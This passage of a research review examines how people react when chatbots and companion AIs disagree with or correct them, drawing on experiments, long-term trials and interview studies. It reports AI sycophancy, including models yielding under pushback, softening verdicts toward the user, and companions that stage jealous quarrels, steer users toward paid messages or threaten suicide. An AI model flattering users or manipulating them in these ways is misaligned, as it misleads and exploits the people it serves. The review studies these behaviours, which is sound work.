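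| Reaction | Direct | Polite | Blurted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Sense of threatened freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers saying they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers saying it had no effect | 52% | 27% | 40% |

Cox and colleagues compared a polite chatbot with a direct one, and three times as many answers to the polite one described a change of plan. Some people who got the direct version wanted to do the opposite out of spite, and one objected to having "a technological parent". But the direct chatbot gave bare orders, such as "You should save your money instead", while the polite one often mentioned a benefit or made the alternative sound appealing. Cox and colleagues were therefore comparing orders with suggestions, and they didn't test a frank opinion backed by reasons.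 They also didn't measure trust, and participants only imagined the decision.

None of these experiments had a chatbot ask permission before disagreeing. The closest evidence is work by Carpenter and Pascual, which Cox and colleagues cite. A direct request followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse seemed less threatening, and got more compliance, than either a plain direct request or a polite one. This suggests that someone can be frank and still leave the decision to the other person.

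People react differently when a chatbot acknowledges their feelings first. *Watching AI Think* (2026) describes a chatbot that displayed supportive "thinking" before it gave advice. Some participants said this made them trust it more and listen more readily, but others found it patronising or fake, and some thought the empathy unnecessary when they had only asked about a habit. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), a few participants suspected manipulation when a chatbot that had failed at a task offered empathy instead of fixing the problem. Both results come from participants' own words, so they show how sympathy can go wrong but not how often. They suggest that a chatbot should acknowledge a feeling only if the person has expressed one, and then get to the point.

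### Criticism from someone with high standards

Research in schools suggests that how people take criticism also depends on why they think they are getting it. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) worked with 44 American seventh-graders, half of them Black and half white, whose teachers were all white. The pupils each wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their teachers marked it with detailed criticism. The researchers then attached one of two notes at random, which the teacher had handwritten in advance. In one, the teacher wrote "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". In the other, the teacher wrote that the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Pupils had about a week to hand in a revision if they wanted to.

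Among Black pupils, 64% revised their essay after the high-standards note and 27% after the other one. After statistical adjustment, the figures were 71% and 17%. Among white pupils, the rates were 82% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. The percentages imply about eleven pupils in each group, so the result for Black pupils is a difference between seven revisions and three. In a second experiment, the high-standards note improved the quality of pupils' final drafts.

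Yeager and colleagues think the note worked because it eased pupils' doubts about the teacher's motive. A Black pupil who gets a page of criticism from a white teacher may reasonably wonder whether the teacher is biased. If the teacher says the criticism comes from high standards and a belief in the pupil, bias becomes a less likely explanation. In the first experiment, the note most helped Black pupils who had distrusted the school beforehand.

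In earlier laboratory studies with university students, praising an essay before criticising it did not improve how Black students responded. Mentioning high standards or expressing confidence in the student didn't help either when the feedback included only one of the two. This is evidence against the common advice to sandwich criticism between compliments.

The effect may depend on initial distrust. *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with 94 undergraduates, whose trust was high from the start. The attempt did not reproduce the result.

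A chatbot's users may also wonder about its motives. One user of the direct chatbot in Cox and colleagues' experiment said it "seemed to have its mind made up", and people in Rathje and colleagues' political experiments thought disagreeable chatbots were biased. Distrustful users might therefore respond better if a chatbot explained why it disagrees, though nobody in these studies tried this. The explanation also has to be believable. Yeager and colleagues included only pupils with average grades of B or C, because they thought weaker pupils would find the note insincere and stronger ones would find it odd.

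### Repairing the damage

Sometimes a correction will upset a user however carefully the chatbot words it. Psychotherapists use the word "rupture" for a strain in their bond with a client or a breakdown in cooperation. A 2018 meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran, reported again in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019), covered 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Patients whose ruptures were repaired had better results from therapy than those whose ruptures were not (r = 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). In a random pair with one patient from each group, the patient whose rupture was repaired would have done better about two times in three.

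Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018) points out that the repair may not have caused the better result, because patients who are already improving may find it easier to make up with their therapist. Training therapists in repair is a better test, and six studies of it found no significant benefit for patients (r = 0.11, −0.09 to 0.30).

The results also do not show that ruptures are good for people. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, combined four studies with 301 clients and found that ruptures were associated with worse therapy outcomes (r = −0.21). They did not test whether repair changes this association.

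*Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* lists the usual steps as inviting the client to talk about the problem, exploring and validating the client's experience of it, and accepting at least part of the responsibility. Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) report that people rated pressing for change as less effective during a rupture but effective in later sessions. These ratings are opinions about what works, not measurements of patient outcomes.

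A chatbot could follow the same steps, but it might well take back the correction when it apologises for the tone. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. If the woman is hurt, the chatbot could apologise for its wording and keep its advice by saying, "I put that too harshly, and I'm sorry. I still think you should talk to her first."

If the correction itself was wrong, the chatbot should withdraw it and explain the mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and Richards (2025) showed people different apologies for chatbots' errors. People generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but when the error involved bias, they preferred empathetic ones.

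### Three ways to correct her

The evidence suggests at least three ways to tell the woman that she shouldn't cut off her sister. The shortest is a plain opinion with reasons:

> "I don't think you should cut her off over this. One missed birthday is poor evidence that she doesn't care, and there may be an explanation you haven't heard. It's your decision, though."

The opening states an opinion because Cox and colleagues' participants resented orders. It disagrees openly, which carried a small penalty in Isley and colleagues' weights, and avoids contempt, which carried the largest. The reminder of freedom in the last sentence comes from Carpenter and Pascual. The reasons let her check the argument, but none of these experiments tested the effect of giving reasons separately.

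A second version starts with her feelings and asks about what the chatbot doesn't know:

> "It hurts when your own sister forgets you, and I agree that she should have called. Has she done this before, and do you know what happened this time? From what you've told me, I think cutting her off would be a mistake."

Acknowledgement, common ground, open questions and hedging all made texts seem more receptive. Here the questions and the hedge are also honest, because the chatbot has heard only one side and the answers could change its mind. It is sympathizing with a hurt she has described, so its sympathy is less likely to seem fake. The chatbot has to give its verdict in the same reply, since she might answer the questions, go to bed and never learn what it thought.

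The third version explains why the chatbot is being frank:

> "I'm telling you this because you care about being fair to people, and I know you can be, even when you're hurt. In the spring you heard your friend out before deciding anything. One missed birthday isn't reason enough to cut your sister off without hearing her out too."

This version follows Yeager and colleagues in combining a high standard with confidence that she can meet it. The detail about her friend makes the confidence believable, so a chatbot should say this only if it remembers such a detail. The compliment needn't make the disagreement seem fake, because Sun and Wang's balanced chatbot seemed no less authentic when it praised people. But this version is the most speculative, since it adapts a teacher's note to pupils. A woman who already trusts her chatbot may gain nothing from it and may find it condescending. Some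 of Cox and colleagues' participants thought even the polite chatbot was patronising.

The therapists' evidence on timing would favour waiting until she has calmed down, but waiting doesn't help if she is about to send her sister the message. In that case the chatbot could give its opinion once, suggest that she wait until the next day to send it, and return to the argument then.

### When softening hides the correction

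A correction is too soft if the woman could read it without realizing that the chatbot thinks her plan is a mistake. "You might find it helpful to consider other ways of looking at this" sounds kind but doesn't tell her whether the chatbot disagrees. She may even take it as approval, as people often did when Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies.

Some of Cox and colleagues' polite replies had this problem. They recommended salad or a bicycle without saying what was wrong with the original plan, and one participant had expected the chatbot "to call out how bad it is". Isley and colleagues quote Llama 4 Scout's reply to someone who had snapped at a person collecting donations. The reply described not wanting to donate as understandable and the reaction as something that "could be seen as a bit harsh", and included "you might have been a bit too mean" only at the end. A reader in a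 hurry could easily miss that verdict, but the reply scored about three standard deviations above the average human comment for receptiveness.

Hedging is useful when it marks real doubt. The chatbot can't tell why the sister forgot, so it should hedge about her motives. But one missed birthday is clearly weak evidence, and hedging that point too would mislead the woman about how strong the objection is.

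Trying to sound gentle can also change a model's verdict. Isley and colleagues had models judge disputes told by the user and the same disputes told in the third person, then scored how often a model blamed the user less when the user told the story. A score of 0.5 meant no overall bias. When the models were instructed to be more receptive, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Naveed and Fain's mildly flattering persona, which raised concerns very gently, pleased users but often gave up correct answers under pressure.

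Isley and colleagues largely avoided this by having the models write their answer first and then reword it without changing the judgement. The scores stayed at 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini, and the replies still became much more receptive. So a model can soften its wording without changing its judgement, but it seems to need to make the judgement first.

Considerate wording carries another risk if the correction is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people were more likely to agree with an incorrect answer from a warm chatbot than from a less warm one. If the sister has in fact ignored the woman for ten years, a kindly worded correction may be more likely than a blunt one to persuade her to abandon a sound decision.

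## What happens to closeness over weeks with a chatbot that challenges its user?

In a three-week trial, people felt less understood by a chatbot that kept challenging them than by one that affirmed them, but they were not noticeably more likely to drop out. People with a neutral chatbot came to feel slightly more understood as the weeks passed, so that feeling can grow without flattery. It is less clear whether it can grow alongside correction, because the challenging chatbot looked for flaws in whatever people told it.

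A single conversation can't show how closeness changes over weeks. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), for example, found lower trust in a chatbot that opposed people's views, but such a reaction could fade with familiarity or turn into dislike.

### How people start to feel close to a chatbot

*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) reports two experiments on what makes people feel close to a chatbot. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. One version of the chatbot was warm and empathetic, one was factual and avoided emotional language, and one had its default settings. People felt closer to the warm version than to the other two. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that the default version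 scored much like the factual one.

In the second experiment, with 158 people, the chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, adapted from an exercise that psychologists use to bring strangers closer together. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to reveal more, those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. Reis, Clark and Holmes's theory of closeness between people would predict a similar sequence. The researchers controlled the questions and the chatbot's tone but only measured the later steps, so people who already felt close may have rated the chatbot as more responsive.

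None of these steps requires agreement, so the woman who plans to cut off her sister could still feel, after the warm correction, that the chatbot had listened. But if she learns that confiding in it usually brings criticism, she may confide less, which would give the chatbot fewer chances to be responsive and would not show up in an eight-minute chat.

### The three-week trial

The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which Ibrahim and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. The longest followed 1,364 adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot.

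Participants who used a chatbot had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, each lasting at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics that Ibrahim and colleagues had designed around questionable plans, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Flattery can do real damage in these situations, and a challenge is often deserved.

All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The second pass removed validating language from the neutral one's replies, and the challenging one had the hidden exchange requesting flaws and contradictions. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote that exchange as though it came from the user, so the model behaved as if the participant had requested criticism, when they had only brought a problem to discuss. At the end, participants rated how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and the ratings confirmed that the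 three styles came across as intended.

The second pass may have made the neutral chatbot slightly cold, because in removing validating language it could easily have deleted "that sounds painful" along with "you're right to leave". If so, some of the affirming chatbot's advantage came from responding to people's feelings, which a correcting chatbot could also do.

### Who felt understood

After every session, participants rated how well the chatbot had understood them. Throughout the trial, people with the affirming chatbot felt more understood than those with either of the other two chatbots. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice.

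That last result is weak evidence that the advice was good, because acting on what an affirming chatbot says often means doing what you already had in mind. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed the advice itself and found that the affirming chatbot gave advice that was more self-focused and less considerate of other people than the other versions did.

Feeling understood was the only rating that rose over the three weeks. It rose a little with the affirming chatbot and slightly less with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues report no rise for the challenging chatbot, so its users' ratings probably stayed roughly level or rose too little to detect.

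This is some evidence that correction slows the growth of closeness. But the main statistical comparisons were all with the affirming chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of being challenged from the effect of not being flattered.

More encouragingly for anyone who wants a less flattering companion, users of the neutral chatbot felt increasingly understood, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. Perhaps they got better at explaining themselves, or got used to the chatbot. They still felt more understood by the people in their lives, but only by 0.56 points. With the affirming chatbot, this gap shrank to 0.13 points.

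Each week, participants also rated how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to the people close to them. Everyone leaned towards people, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the affirming group than in the neutral group (p = 0.034 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference between the groups appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

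Ibrahim and colleagues then estimated what might explain this difference. Feeling understood statistically explained 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful 48%, and being in a better mood 34%. Feeling more certain of one's own view did not explain it. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the explanations overlap. They can't establish causes, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to feel understood, but the main risk for a chatbot that stops affirming people may be that it seems less understanding.

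### Did the challenging chatbot drive people away?

About 16% of the people with a chatbot did not complete all twelve sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three styles. If people found it hard to be challenged every other day, there should have been some sign of it in these rates.

It is a weak test, though, because participants earned about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for finishing, and couldn't switch to a more agreeable chatbot without leaving the trial. With roughly 340 people per style, the trial could also have missed a difference of five percentage points, and a company would care about losing 5% of its users. The result suggests that people can tolerate constant challenge, but it is little evidence of whether they would keep using a challenging chatbot in their own time.

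In another of the five studies, 500 participants each described a personal situation and discussed it with all three chatbots in random order, for three turns each, without being told which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% picked the affirming chatbot as the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The topic and order of the conversations didn't significantly affect their choice.

The published test statistic implies that the other two chatbots were the first choice of 125 and 102 people. The challenging one was therefore the first choice of either 25% or 20% of participants, depending on which figure belongs to it. That is a sizeable minority for a chatbot that had just criticised their reasoning.

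People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups didn't differ in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where each person met only one chatbot, people called the flattering one objective about as often as the disapproving one. Trying several chatbots side by side may help some people see the difference, although most who did so still preferred to be affirmed.

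Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a style will not be enough to protect them from flattery, which seems right. But three turns give only a first impression, so the choice test can't show what people would want after a month.

### What affirmation provides

Two of the shorter studies help explain the preference. In one, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on and rated how important different kinds of support would be, from someone close to them or from an AI. In the other, 391 people discussed such a situation with the affirming or the neutral chatbot and rated the support they received. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations.

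| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from AI | Received more from the affirming chatbot than from the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | No significant difference | No significant difference |

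The affirming chatbot was best at providing what people would normally go to a friend for. A correcting chatbot can compete with it on the first row of the table, but esteem is harder to provide. The correcting chatbot could recognise the woman's strengths, as the teachers did in their high-standards notes, but it can't validate her decision.

In the fifth study, 592 people discussed a problem with either the affirming or the neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand than those who used the neutral one (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (0.27).

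In the three-week trial, people with the affirming chatbot were also less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. The effect is small, but it suggests that the closeness flattery produces isn't purely beneficial. Flattery had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how understood people felt by other humans. There was also no sign that the challenging chatbot made people feel worse, since emotional wellbeing didn't differ between the three chatbots.

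In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single affirming conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues found that flattered participants felt much more in the right, but they compared flattery with disapproval. Some of their effect may have come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves, as a deserved correction is supposed to do.

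### Does the appeal of a warm chatbot last?

The neutral and challenging chatbots never overtook the affirming one. In a longer trial that tested a different chatbot quality, the less appealing chatbots caught up considerably.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, from being formal and impersonal to joking, claiming feelings and experiences of its own, and showing a personal interest in the user.

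To control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with its user, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. Adding the vector makes the model seek a relationship more, subtracting it makes the model avoid one, and scaling it changes the strength of the effect. The trial used five strengths, from −1 to +1. Steering also stopped participants from changing the chatbot's manner by asking. In tests with simulated users who said things like "talk to me like we're close friends", steered models barely changed, while models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

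Participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones.

| Rating | Average lead of the relationship-seeking chatbots (points) | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Lead fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | No significant difference | No significant change in the lead |
| Understanding and connection | 10.3 | Fell in all groups, and faster at higher doses |
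| Sadness when the week's chats ended | 6.0 | Rose in all groups, and faster at higher doses |

People grew tired of the relationship-seeking chatbots and warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones at about the same rate. If these trends had continued, the two kinds would have become equally engaging after about eleven more sessions, although nobody tested that. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on preferences from single conversations, where relationship-seeking chatbots have their greatest advantage.

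The moderate dose of +0.5 was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the full dose put people off. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, so existing chatbots were already fairly close to the moderate dose.

The trial may have varied how much the chatbot disagreed with people, although it wasn't designed to. On standard tests, the model's sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the dose went from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than participants experienced. So the chatbots that people grew to like more were probably less sycophantic as well as colder. This is a reason to hope that people's dislike of a less agreeable chatbot might fade, but we can't tell whether they were getting used to the coldness, the candour or both.

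Half of the participants discussed UK policy, rather than their personal lives, with a chatbot that argued for a proposal. The chatbot was in effect challenging anyone who opposed the proposal. Participants rated the policy conversations 4.3 points more helpful than the personal ones and, over the whole month, about as engaging. But these averages include people who agreed with the chatbot all along, and it is much easier to hear objections to your views on policy than to your views about your family.

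Feeling understood rose slightly in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial but fell in Kirk and colleagues'. The affirming chatbot's advantage grew, while the relationship-seeking chatbot's shrank. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than jokes and professions of interest do, but the relationship-seeking chatbots were also more sycophantic, so that can't be the whole explanation. The trials also used different models, topics and questions. Kirk and colleagues combined feeling understood with feeling connected, and their participants talked to the chatbot five days a week, so some may have run out of things to say.

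Some participants also grew more attached to the chatbot as they enjoyed it less. About 23% became sadder to finish their week's conversations while liking the chatbot less. Relationship-seeking chatbots produced one extra case for every 23 people, compared with relationship-avoiding ones, and led to no measurable improvement in emotional or social health over the month. If being corrected makes users less attached to a companion AI, they might therefore be losing a kind of attachment that does them little good.

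### Getting attached to a new chatbot

Participants in both trials used a chatbot they had no history with. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.AI. They surveyed 303 of these users, then had 110 chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot running GPT-4.1. They instructed it to be a companion, listen and keep its replies short, and it could refer back to earlier sessions. Participants rated it on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companions.

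The table shows how many points lower they rated the new chatbot on some of these measures, which mostly used seven-point scales.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Connection | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Comfort and liking, as with a friend | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Sense that the companion is irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
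| Distress at the thought of losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that from the third week, people began to see the new chatbot more as they saw their own companion. The differences between the two did shrink after the second week, but in the fourth week they were mostly about the same size as in the first. Eight or nine of the 22 measures differed significantly in the first week (one was borderline), and nine did in the fourth. People seem to have carried over their feelings about their own companion, been disappointed in the second session, and then recovered. By the fourth week, 84 of the 110 participants remained, and they may have liked the chatbot more than those who left.

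The recovery means that a bad second conversation need not determine how the relationship develops. If researchers had stopped after week 2, they would have concluded that people were quickly becoming less close to the new chatbot. A dip in closeness after a disagreement might also be temporary, and a single measurement taken straight afterwards would miss any recovery.

But this chatbot was not designed to disagree with users, and it was probably quite agreeable. GPT 4.1 Mini, a smaller model from the same family, gave the highest share of sycophantic replies in Jain and colleagues' test when it knew nothing about the user. So the study suggests how quickly people come to like a new companion, but it doesn't show whether they would like a candid one.

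In the last three rows of the table, which are relevant to a company worried about losing users, people's own companions were still significantly ahead after four weeks. If a companion criticises a user's plan, a more agreeable rival may soon feel pleasant to talk to, but it will take longer to feel irreplaceable. Interviews with people who have such a bond provide better evidence of how they react when their companion disagrees.

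### Constant challenge and occasional correction

Unlike a real companion AI, Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots did not remember earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by giving half of their participants a chatbot that did. Participants noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the chatbot without memory. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, but mostly had no significant effect on how people felt about it. The lack of memory is therefore probably not a serious flaw in a three-week trial of closeness, though memory may matter more over a longer period.

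The trial's three-week length is a bigger limitation. Users could become annoyed with a challenging chatbot in that time but might not yet find out that it was right. In Overall and colleagues' study of couples, the benefits of direct criticism emerged over the following year. The trial also used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and a newer model might choose its objections better or express them more considerately.

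The most important difference is that the challenging chatbot criticised people routinely. Suppose the woman discusses twelve decisions with a chatbot over three weeks, and three of them are unwise. A chatbot that corrects her when she needs it would object three times, while the challenging one might object twelve times. If each objection reduces closeness a little, honest correction would reduce it far less than the trial suggests. Routine objections are also less useful to her, because if the chatbot finds fault with every plan, she can't tell from its objection whether cutting off her sister is unwise.

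On the other hand, occasional correction might hurt more each time. Someone whose chatbot questions everything soon gets used to it and may stop taking it personally, but a user who has had nine supportive replies could be shocked when the tenth is a correction. We can't tell from the trial which effect is larger, because each participant's chatbot kept the same style from the first session to the last.

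## How do people already attached to a companion take disagreement from it?

People with an established companion describe responding to its disagreement by debating with it, telling it to stop, dropping the subject or threatening to delete it. In four interview studies, they mostly blame break-ups with their companion on changes in its memory or personality, or in their own lives, and hardly ever on an honest correction. But their companions seldom corrected them, so this is weak evidence that the bond would survive regular correction.

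### Companions that people choose and shape

Participants in the experiments used whichever chatbot the researchers gave them. People who already have a companion have usually chosen it, adjusted its personality and stayed because they liked the result.

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people in romantic or other intimate relationships with a chatbot, whom they found mainly through the Chinese platform Rednote. The relationships had lasted from one month to almost five years. One participant compared herself to a film director. If her companion didn't follow the storyline, she edited his reply or had him produce a new one.

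A user like this can get rid of a correction without leaving. If the woman who plans to cut off her sister dislikes her companion's opinion, she can regenerate the reply until he agrees, or rewrite his personality so that he always takes her side. An unwelcome correction may do less damage to an existing bond than the experiments suggest, but only because the user can avoid hearing it.

The work of shaping a companion also gives people a reason to put up with it. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *The fragility of AI companionship*, interviewed 25 Chinese-speaking users on four continents. One participant had given up on AI boyfriends after the last one broke down, because training a new one each time was exhausting. Someone who expects replacing a companion to take that much work may tolerate a disagreement that would put off a newcomer.

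Some people also come to dislike having so much control over their companion. Six of the participants Pang and colleagues interviewed had deleted all their instructions because they wanted the companion to be independent. One said that even giving the companion a prompt had felt like "bullying him". In principle, these users should want a companion that can disagree with them.

### Debating, setting limits and deleting

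For *The Real Her?*, Zhang and Li (2025) interviewed 14 women in China for about half an hour each in July and August 2024. They advertised for women in a romantic or intimate relationship with an AI, though some participants described their AI as a friend or counsellor. The paper lists three ways of dealing with conflict: debating with the AI, setting boundaries and ending the interaction.

The quotations for all three responses come from the same woman, a 32-year-old who had used her companion for half a year, so they don't represent three types of user. When they discussed politics, she used the conversation to explore other angles rather than try to change its views. When it gave advice she didn't like, she told it to stop, several times if necessary. She said she would just delete the AI if a conflict became too much.

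The same person can evidently react differently depending on the subject. Advice about a sister resembles the unwelcome advice more than the political debate, so the woman in our example might tell her companion to drop it. The threat of deletion is harder to interpret because the interviewee said what she would do but gave no example of having done it.

Others in the study differed on whether they wanted to be challenged. One disliked getting advice from AI and just wanted it to listen and comfort her. Another complained that her AI was "always agreeable and never challenges me", which made the conversation less engaging. She also found AI boyfriends more attentive than real ones, so she seems to have enjoyed the attention even though she wanted to be challenged.

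People can also respond by continuing the relationship but confiding less. One man interviewed by Zhang and Xie discussed his career with his companion and concluded that their values were too far apart. He kept talking to it about careers but no longer asked whether he should quit his job. The companion may have misunderstood him, so this isn't a clear case of correction.

### What breaks the bond

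*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives the most detailed account of break-ups. In the spring and summer of 2026, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. The interviews lasted 66 minutes on average, and 13 participants also shared material from their chats. Thirteen of the 16 had had conflicts with their companion. Seven had broken up with it, and five of them later went back.

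Lost continuity was one of the main causes of conflict and break-ups. One man stopped telling his companion about arguments with his mother because it kept losing the context and he would have had to explain everything again. A woman lost access to a long conversation after updating the app. Others drifted away because their exams were over, they had recovered from a break-up with a human partner, or the companion couldn't share physical experiences with them.

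The closest thing to correction came from safety restrictions. When one 18-year-old told her companion that she loved it, it replied that she should love someone in the real world. She found this very hurtful, but she kept telling it how she felt for three or four days, until it agreed to be her partner.

Another woman fought with her Claude-based companion whenever tighter restrictions made it refuse intimate conversation. She protested, "You weren't like this before!" When it said it couldn't promise to stay the same, she asked whether it was being dishonest now, since it had once promised to love her forever. Yet she was glad that it nudged her to do the right thing, and said she now took her medication much more regularly. She could accept being told what to do, at least by a companion that still seemed on her side.

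Most participants blamed the company for such changes rather than the companion. Blaming the company protects the bond, but it also gives people an excuse to ignore what the companion tells them. If the woman's companion has backed her for months and suddenly questions her plan, she may decide that an update has changed him and never consider whether he is right. She would have less reason to blame an update if he had disagreed with her from the start, though none of these studies tested that.

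Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, found a similar reaction on Reddit. One user, who had been chatting affectionately with a companion, told it some good news. The companion thanked the user but said they also needed to meet people and tell real people about their life, which left the user "in shock". Another user, however, was pleased to realise that a companion was "not just here to validate me" and was helping them grow.

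The researchers used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges with companions from 248,830 posts and to classify the AI's role in each. The AI was a friend in 36% of the exchanges, a romantic partner in 31% and a coach in 13%. So a fair number of people describe companions that guide them as well as comfort them, although a companion that coaches someone can also flatter them.

### Can agreement make a companion seem less real?

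Pang and colleagues argue that rejection can make a companion seem more real, because users associate rejection with human behaviour. Their main example is a woman who modelled her companion on a man she was in love with, and wrote in its instructions that he didn't like her. When she asked the companion if she could be his girlfriend and it said no, she felt that the real man had rejected her again. But she had scripted the rejection herself, so this is better evidence of how strongly role-play can affect people than of how they take honest disagreement.

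Two other participants are more informative. One had built her own AI with a former girlfriend. After the breakup, she asked the AI to be her girlfriend, and it refused. It still refuses, and she now thinks of it as family. The other had a companion that scolded her for overworking and pointed out that her heart rate was too high. Neither case is quite a reasoned correction of a belief, but both relationships survived even though the companion didn't go along with what the user wanted.

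Constant agreement can make users doubt whether there is anyone to have a relationship with. Several people Zhang and Xie interviewed wondered whether they had become attached to an AI or to a reflection of themselves. One said that talking to the AI was like looking in a mirror. Zhang and Xie think sycophancy made these doubts worse.

That is plausible, but the interviewers asked specifically about moments of uncertainty, so they were likely to hear about doubts. Flattery is also only one possible cause. People who have written a companion's personality have good reason to hear themselves in its replies, even when it disagrees with them.

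For other users, agreement strengthens the bond. Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a second paper on the same 16 people, describes a woman who told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away was "actually a very smart thing to do". She took the flattery as good judgement, and came to trust the companion more and ask for its opinion more often.

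### Quarrels that companions start

Some companions argue with their users for reasons unrelated to honesty. In one role-play described by Chen and Hiniker, a companion playing a professor became obsessed with the male student sitting next to the user and kept accusing her of being unfaithful. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back, which quickly used up her free messages for the day. She then had to pay for more.

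Chen and Hiniker report that these quarrels left people feeling baited. They class the quarrels among "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

An honest correction is about the user's belief or plan, and she is free to reject it, whereas the staged quarrels were about her loyalty, and she could end them by giving the companion more attention. The two can sound alike. One companion told a user that her party dress didn't look good, which might pass for frank advice, but it then complained that the dress would attract attention. When she tried to leave the companion, it threatened to kill itself.

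It is less clear whether companies plan these scenes. Chen and Hiniker infer the purpose from the companions' behaviour and its effects. A chatbot playing a boyfriend may instead be imitating romantic fiction, where jealousy is common. Another user had created the possessive companion from a character in a book.

These examples and a similar one from the paper involve four women with jealous or quarrelsome companions. Three were still in the relationship when the researchers interviewed them. If people stay through groundless accusations, a reasoned objection to a plan seems unlikely to drive many of them away. But staged quarrels could make honest correction less effective, because a user whose companion has picked fights that led to a paywall has good reason to be suspicious the next time it disagrees with her.

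### The switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which flattered people less. About three months earlier, the company had withdrawn an especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The switch was a messy natural experiment, because people attached to the older model got a less agreeable one without asking for it.

Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its removal of GPT-4o within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

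OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers can still use it, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Three days earlier, an update to GPT-5.2 Instant had changed its response style. The later GPT-5.3 Instant included changes based on user feedback about tone and conversational flow, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Some people didn't want a replacement at all, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on their attempts to recreate the old model in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

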